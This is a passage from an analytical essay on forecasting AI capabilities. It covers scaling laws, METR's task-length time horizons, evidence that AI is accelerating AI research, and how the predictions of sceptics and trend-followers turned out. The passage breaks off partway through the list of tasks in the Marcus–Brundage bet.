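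Patel's sceptic adds that models already predict the next token better than people do. If prediction error measured general ability, models would have overtaken people by 2023. Yet a model could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Part of the explanation is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on difficult reasoning, and the model's probability for the correct token in those places rises from 10% to 90%. The loss falls by only about 0.02. A model could achieve the same reduction by getting slightly better at predicting product descriptions.

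In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large models have but small ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Versions of GPT-3 could hardly do short sums until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores rose abruptly. If abilities often appear this way, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting them, and the failures of current models are weak evidence that their successors will fail too.

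Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%, while one that does so 80% of the time scores 33%, and at 95% the score is 77%. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly.

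The same arithmetic made models' results on Apple's puzzles look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. But a sum with four of its five digits correct is useless to someone who needs the right answer, so for that person the ability does arrive abruptly. Partial credit helps a forecaster only if someone has thought of the task in advance and can measure progress on it while models still fail.

Results from small models can also be misleading about what larger models can learn. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied "impossible languages", which are versions of English scrambled by rules that no human language follows. Earlier experiments with GPT-2 had suggested that language models learn such languages less well than real ones. The study measured learning by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Reordering the words by a fixed rule raised perplexity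 by 58% for a small GPT-2, but by only 17% for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. When the order was random, leaving no rule to learn, larger models did not close the gap.

All these models are transformers, so the large gap in GPT-2 was not a fixed property of the architecture. The larger models had been trained on far more text before the experiment began, so it does not show that size alone made the difference. There was also no clear threshold, with a gap of 39% for a Llama model with one billion weights and 37% for one with three billion.

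### How much the curve depends on the transformer

Hestness, Narang and colleagues found scaling laws in recurrent networks before the transformer became dominant (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). Recurrent networks read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. In the paper's word-prediction experiments, the loss was proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.066, so ten times as much data lowered it by 14%. Two different recurrent designs had nearly the same exponent. Two designs for speech recognition also shared an exponent, a much steeper −0.30. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, and the steepness seemed to depend on the kind of data.

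Architecture can help a forecaster judge how quickly scaling will lower prediction error if it changes the slope of the scaling curve. The change from recurrent networks to transformers seems to have done this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows with scale. When the researchers undid four later improvements to the transformer, the slope hardly changed.

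They then extrapolated to the amounts of computation developers used in 2023. They estimated that algorithms at that scale had become 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM, and that the move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated the transformer's advantage at a factor of about seven, or 20% of the progress over nine years.

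The higher estimate depends heavily on the extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The experiments also included only a plain, single-layer LSTM, not newer recurrent designs. More careful tuning might have improved the LSTM's results, since far fewer people have studied how to scale LSTMs than transformers.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, critics are correct that architecture matters a great deal, although large changes are rare. Ord argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result without improving how results scale. This fits most changes to the transformer since 2017, but not the introduction of the transformer itself. Ord also suggests that a new architecture with better returns to scale could bring a sudden jump in abilities, because companies already have huge data centres to run it on.

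The same study describes a series of similar transformers, each trained with more computation than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, only because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it does not grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Extrapolating the 63% as progress in algorithms therefore means extrapolating growth in computation, and this part of the progress will stop if that growth stops.

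### When the training text runs short

The Chinchilla formula implies that a shortage of text would be serious. With only 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, the loss of even an infinitely large model would not fall below about 1.85.

Patel's sceptic said in December 2023 that high-quality text would run out the following year. The sceptic also estimated that training a model to write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a human's would take 10³⁵ operations and 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. At 20 tokens per weight, 10³⁵ operations correspond to about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so the sceptic was assuming a supply of around six trillion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has since trained on 45 trillion. The comparison is rough because some of those tokens came from documents with images, but developers clearly found more training data than the sceptic expected.

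The sceptic was still right that nobody would find 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The bigger mistake was the estimate that the ability required 10³⁵ training operations, five billion times the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-4. No company could have come close to that by November 2026, when, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, several proof checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. The estimate came from extrapolating the scaling curves, so extrapolation can produce forecasts that are far too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

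### GPT-4.5 and the claims of a plateau

Patel's sceptic already saw signs of a plateau in 2023, because Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 despite using an estimated five times as much computation. The claim became much more common in November 2024, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it would not "crush benchmarks".

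The formula predicts a modest improvement. Andrej Karpathy, who had early access, said that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 had used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In the formula, a tenfold increase over Chinchilla's computation lowers the loss only from 1.94 to 1.86. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's loss, so outsiders cannot check whether it followed the curve. The release was better evidence for Ord's complaint about costs than for the claim that scaling had stopped working.

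By then, developers had found another way to use computation. Patel's sceptic had said that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to increase a model's underlying abilities. Nine months later, OpenAI introduced o1, whose accuracy on difficult competition mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although the models cost more to run. Reinforcement learning may only have drawn out abilities that the pretrained models already had, but this matters little for forecasting what the finished models can do.

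Reinforcement learning also requires steep increases in computation. OpenAI's chart for o1 showed steady gains only because the computation axis was logarithmic. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer chains of thought. Since the growth of pretraining had also stalled, Ord expected less progress from additional computation than many people did, with more of that progress coming from using more computation for each answer.

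Over the following year, models improved rapidly on at least some tests, including ARC-AGI-3. This does not refute Ord's account of where the gains come from, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning and how much from better training.

### The falling price of a given score

Longer answers are less of a burden if tokens get cheaper or models need fewer of them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports measurements by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents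 a question.

The cost of reaching a score falls fastest when the score is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. The rate also varies by subject: it is 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a somewhat lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye say that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader objected that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the decline in price. Another pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts and human checking, and expected those costs to fall much more slowly.

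The estimate measures the cost of repeating a score that some model has already reached, so it does not answer Ord's argument about training. The first model to reach a higher score may still need far more computation than the previous record holder. But high running costs are a weak reason to expect a new ability to remain impractical, because costs that fall 13-fold a year fall a hundredfold in less than two years. Redwood Research also found that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every three months, even under strict limits on cost.

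## The trend in the length of tasks that AI completes

Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but an employer or regulator can infer little from that about the work the model can do. METR's time horizons are more useful for this because they measure progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete take skilled people, whether minutes, hours or days. Many forecasts of rapid progress now start from the trend in these time horizons.

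### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They compiled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

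METR then timed skilled people, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

Next, the researchers ran 13 AI models on the tasks, with software that let them use tools, and recorded how often each model succeeded. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

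P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 50 minutes would complete about 80% of ten-minute tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical, the same model would complete about 20% of tasks that take a little over four hours.

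Finally, METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily divide up, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row do not count as a thousand-hour task.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues mentioned that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, but only six models supported the faster rate, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*.

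METR revised the test in January 2026 because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. It removed flawed tasks and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On the revised set, horizons doubled every four months among models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months among those from 2025 alone. According to the forum post, growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly.

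The models soon became too capable for this set of tasks too, and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), with tasks that it estimated would take people far longer. The slowdown had not arrived by then. According to a report in The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about a work week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

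### Extrapolating from March 2025

A forecaster who trusted the seven-month trend in March 2025 would have expected just under three doublings by November 2026, from 50 minutes to about six hours. The same trend would not have reached a work week of about 40 hours until around June 2028.

The faster rate that Kwa and colleagues mentioned would have given a more accurate forecast. Doubling every five months gives 13 hours by November 2026, and doubling every three months gives 85. The forecast depended mostly on which part of the curve one extrapolated, and in March 2025 it looked safer to use six years of data than one. The slower trend gave too low a forecast even from a starting point much closer to the target date. A METR employee recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend, continued from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, implied somewhat less than 20 hours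 by the end of 2026.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because METR changed the tasks in between. It also relied on estimates for some of the human times, since timing people on week-long tasks is very expensive. The 2,529 hours in the original study would cover only about 63 attempts at such tasks. But to explain the whole difference, the new times would have to be too long by a factor of more than six.

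Results from before the November update also make that explanation unlikely. Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The seven-month trend predicted about two and a half hours for that month. METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end was about twice the prediction.

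With the same margin, a single model's result establishes little about the rate of growth. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 50 minutes in February 2025, a horizon of 5 hours a year later implies a doubling about every five months, while a horizon of 66 hours implies a doubling about every two months. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set.

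A trend through many models is steadier than a comparison of two, but recent models matter a lot for judging whether growth has changed. At 80% success, for example, the horizon rose only from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Anyone who fitted a line in December 2025 would have concluded that reliability was barely improving, but the horizon then jumped to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

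The choice of doubling time matters just as much for the next forecast. The table extends both trends from 40 hours in November 2026, using Kwa and colleagues' figure of 167 working hours in a month.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| November 2027 | 130 hours (about three weeks) | 400 hours (about ten weeks) |
| November 2028 | 430 hours (about eleven weeks) | 4,100 hours (about two years) |

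The projections differ by a factor of three after one year and nine after two. Kwa and colleagues originally expected models to reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. At the current rate, models would reach it around mid-2027.

### AI that helps to build AI

Both columns of the table assume a constant rate, but AI may now be changing that rate. Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and holding about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

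The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released.

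That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

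METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the contributions of each cause add together, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own.

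Outsiders can check very little of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it could give competitors "a road map" and admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The benchmark scores support a claim that progress has sped up, but the 80% figure depends largely on METR's judgment. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, so AI would account for less of it.

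If METR is right about the cause, the trend reinforces itself, because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. This makes extrapolation much harder. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A 40-hour horizon would then grow to about 580 hours in a year, compared with about 400 if the doubling time stayed constant. If each doubling instead took 10% more time, because discoveries get harder, the horizon would reach about 320 hours. METR's error margins are far too wide to distinguish these three cases within the year, but after two years the horizons would be about 55,000, 4,100 and 1,600 hours.

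The accelerating version reaches infinity after three years, so something would have to slow it down before then. Research includes work that AI may not speed up much, such as waiting for experiments to run. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times faster. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident of its conclusion.

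METR's earlier tests of the curve's shape cannot settle this either. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But most of the feedback METR found at Anthropic came later. METR also decided against fitting a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny changes in the data would greatly shift the predicted ceiling.

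### Whether capability has a unit

Saying "twice as fast" also assumes that equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of progress. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30. A maths test, by contrast, can show that someone who scores six out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not by how much.

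The time horizon has a proper unit, but its hours measure how long people take, and an extra hour need not stand for a fixed amount of AI ability. On METR's first estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 gained more hours over Opus 4.5 than all its predecessors had gained together. Few people would call that step a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5, but Lewis points out that it would be one if every hour stood for the same amount of ability.

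The Epoch index assumes that a model's score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve as the model improves, and that assumption fixes how much ability each extra percentage point represents. A different curve could fit the scores equally well and give different gaps in ability between models. Researchers also keep writing new benchmarks to suit the latest models. If those benchmarks changed in character around 2024, that change could explain the acceleration that both the index and the time horizons show in that year.

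Lewis's argument is a serious problem for claims about how fast intelligence is growing, and it weakens METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, which compares slopes on an index. It is much less of a problem for a forecast that models will complete half of METR's month-long tasks by a certain date, because that forecast can be checked without a unit of capability. Lewis himself says that the index, which rises in roughly a straight line, and the time horizon, which rises exponentially, show essentially the same trend on different scales. Extrapolating either one should therefore give similar predictions about which tasks models will complete. Estimating what those tasks are worth to an employer requires other evidence.

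### Tidy tasks and company work

Several critics object to the tasks themselves. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into them but rejected the premise that the time humans take to complete a task measures its difficulty. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete one task, writing code to process payments. A task can take that long because it contains a hard idea or many easy steps, and these need not be equally difficult for an AI model.

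In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR acknowledges. A program scores all of them, none requires dealing with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. He also considers METR's sample of people far too small and drawn too much from its own circle.

If the sample made every human time wrong by the same factor, the line would move up or down without changing its slope. A tenfold error would shift a forecast by 23 months at the original doubling time and by a year at the current one. The problem would be worse if the error grew with task length, which is quite possible because so few people have attempted the longest tasks.

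Kwa and colleagues tested the complaint that their tasks are unrealistic by rating the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. The doubling time was even shorter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. However, these checks covered models only up to early 2025. A program also scored every task, so the checks don't show whether progress is slower on work that no program can score.

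AI models' time horizons are much shorter on work inside Google and OpenAI than benchmark scores suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses figures from both companies on tasks that their own staff gave to AI models. The models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

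Much of that gap may come from differences in whose work was timed. METR's human times come from people who are new to a project. When METR compared times for a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's times reflect how long its own researchers would need, accounting for this difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are also estimates, because Naam converted index scores into hours using a rule of thumb.

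OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a more flattering result from the same kind of work: its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. This is compatible with Naam's figure of 16 minutes for 80% success, because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. A logistic curve that passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at just under three hours predicts about 35% for tasks twice as long, which matches OpenAI's figure for tasks of four to eight hours. The match is only rough, since Naam adjusted one of the figures, but it suggests that an agent can be useful on long tasks and still fail one short task in five.

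A constant gap between benchmarks and company work would only delay the forecasts. Even a 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. More importantly, Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The rise from 23% to 46% suggests otherwise. If the curve kept the same slope, the agents' 50% horizon grew about fivefold in seven months, doubling about every three months.

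Both observations could be correct if the agents improved mainly on long tasks and remained careless on short ones. METR's figures showed this pattern until Mythos Preview. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Five months of data on one company's 80% horizon are too few to establish a lasting slowdown, but they are a good reason not to use METR's trend to predict when AI will be able to work without supervision. A user who has to check every result gains much less from a 46% success rate than from a 99% success rate.

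### Judgment without a quick answer

On the judgment tasks in the November update, METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings on evaluation design are consistent only if a design can pass METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

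The same model can write a difficult proof and misjudge a philosophical argument, using the same layers and the same way of producing text. A critic who sees the misjudgment as an inevitable limit of the transformer architecture would have to identify something that judgment requires and proofs do not. The fixed number of layers is a poor candidate, because proofs also need many dependent steps. The accumulation of errors is also a poor candidate when the answer is as short as a score, because there is little text over which errors could build up.

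A simpler explanation is the lack of quick feedback in training. The value of a research direction, for example, may take months to become clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on a fourth, a machine learning test whose setup recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, but there was too little early data to be sure.

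If the problem is missing feedback, a developer who found a reliable way to score judgment should be able to raise performance without changing the network, whereas if the problem is the architecture, better scoring should make little difference. Opus 5.5's progress on evaluation design is slight evidence against a fixed limit, but outsiders cannot rule out that a change to the network helped.

A lack of feedback could still hold models back for a long time. Developers could train one model to imitate expert judges and use it to score another, but the second model might learn to score well without making better decisions. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have no trend to extrapolate for the work that depends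 most on judgment.

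## How the forecasts of sceptics and trend-followers turned out

Since 2021, sceptics, enthusiasts and professional forecasters have published many dated predictions about language models. Comparing these predictions with what happened shows roughly which forecasting methods work for which questions.

### Contests that experts lost to the models

Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* reports the results of a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. People with strong forecasting records predicted future scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best American high-school students. The best scores at the time were 44% on MMLU and about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected 57% and 13% by June 2022, and thought a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. The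 actual scores were 68% and 50%.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. He was surprised that the forecasters predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, a level that models nearly reached three years early. Extrapolating the trend would not have predicted this either. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

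The result also depended on luck. The 50% score came from a single paper about a model called Minerva, which appeared one day before the contest's deadline. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

Steinhardt's next predictions, made in mid-2022 for July 2023, were much more accurate, with both results fairly close to the middle of the range he expected. But researchers in general kept underestimating language models. Experts surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022 expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

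The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a more recent example. In late 2025, the institute asked a panel to predict the best score that models would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. However, one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five where the forecast for 2026 implied about two.

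### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest ran a larger survey around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI analysed the results. The 421 participants came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. The participants were far more inclined than most people to expect rapid progress, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

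| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
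| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are impressive, but some participants may have made them after OpenAI announced o3, which happened while the survey was open. Those participants had to extrapolate much less, because o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%.

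Participants' explanations for their Cybench forecasts suggest two reasons the median was too low. Some ignored the existing trend and argued from how hard the test seemed. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast made with a formal method was too high, as the participants' forecasts were. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended the trend in models' Chatbot Arena ratings, then converted the ratings into benchmark scores. They predicted that the best system would score 87% by January 2026, and warned that this might be too low because their method left out the gains from longer reasoning. The prediction was about six points too high.

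The revenue forecast was too low by almost a factor of two. The starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold. This fits poorly with the common view that benchmark scores rise quickly while usefulness lags, because even these enthusiasts expected too little commercial growth.

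People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than others did, but were no more accurate. Knowing someone's view of the distant future therefore helps little in judging how well they will predict the next year.

### Ajeya Cotra scores her own year

The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey, although she overestimated nearly every benchmark and predicted only $17 billion in revenue. In January 2026, she predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by December would be 24 hours, up from just under five, and gave a 20% chance that it would be about 40 hours or more. By early March, she considered 24 hours too low. The best models had reached about 40 hours by November, at the edge of the range she had thought likely.

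Cotra also chose ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August, she reviewed them with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

| Area | Easier task | August 2026 | Harder task | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
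| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

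Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of tasks completed is less striking. Her probabilities implied that AI would complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by the end of December, and by mid-August it had completed about three easier ones and one harder one. She also noted that she had picked easily specified tasks, which tend to be easier for AI.

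The differences between areas are more revealing than the total. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of Cotra's forecast, while progress in event planning was roughly on schedule or behind. No step in planning a wedding is obviously beyond a language model, and companies would profit from selling the service. Cotra attributes the slower progress in event planning to poor reliability and judgment, which would do more damage in a long project with real suppliers and guests.

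### Marcus's record

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus made 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium confidence and two with low confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) had not arrived, models still hallucinated, agents were unreliable, and most AI companies made no profit.

The score is probably fair, but many of the predictions were safe. About half of the 17 were that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, reasoning errors or hallucinations. A prediction that hallucinations will persist comes true whether models make up half their answers or one in a hundred. *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, put the chance of AGI in 2025 at only 4% in October 2025, so few forecasters there disagreed with him by then.

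But Marcus was answering people who had predicted much more. Elon Musk had said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collected many forecasts of this kind and found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI. One person expected an AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another predicted a score of 75% on a difficult exam where the best model reached about 37%. Taylor adds that the collection is not representative, because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

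Some optimists in the collection did better because they predicted a measured quantity. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, said in 2025 that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours at a 50% success rate. The forecast was correct by that standard, though Schrittwieser may have had a higher success rate in mind.

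Marcus's predictions for 2026 had a mixed record by early December. He was probably right that household robots would be mostly demonstrations, and that interest in world models and neurosymbolic AI would grow. He also predicted that a backlash would grow and that AI would become an issue in the midterm elections for the first time, but he gave no threshold for judging either prediction.

Marcus's financial forecast looks worst. He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble and the moment Wall Street began to lose confidence. In November 2026, Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in the largest stock market flotation ever, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* (2026). Marcus had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the forecast hard to refute. Two years earlier, he had admitted to being "flat out wrong about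 investors".

Whether his forecast of no AGI in 2026 or 2027 holds depends on how AGI is defined. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, February 2026) argues that the term has always meant flexible competence across a wide range of situations, and that high scores on well-known tests do not establish such competence. By that standard, a system that can prove famous theorems but cannot organise a wedding is not AGI. But the standard does not specify how much competence is enough, so people who agree on what a system can do could still disagree about whether it is AGI.

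### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus has also accepted a test with a pass mark. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, describe a bet between him and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, as decided by judges whom both accept. The tasks are:

- following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh;
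- answering questions about a new novel;
- writing accurate obituaries of newspaper quality;
- mastering the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert;
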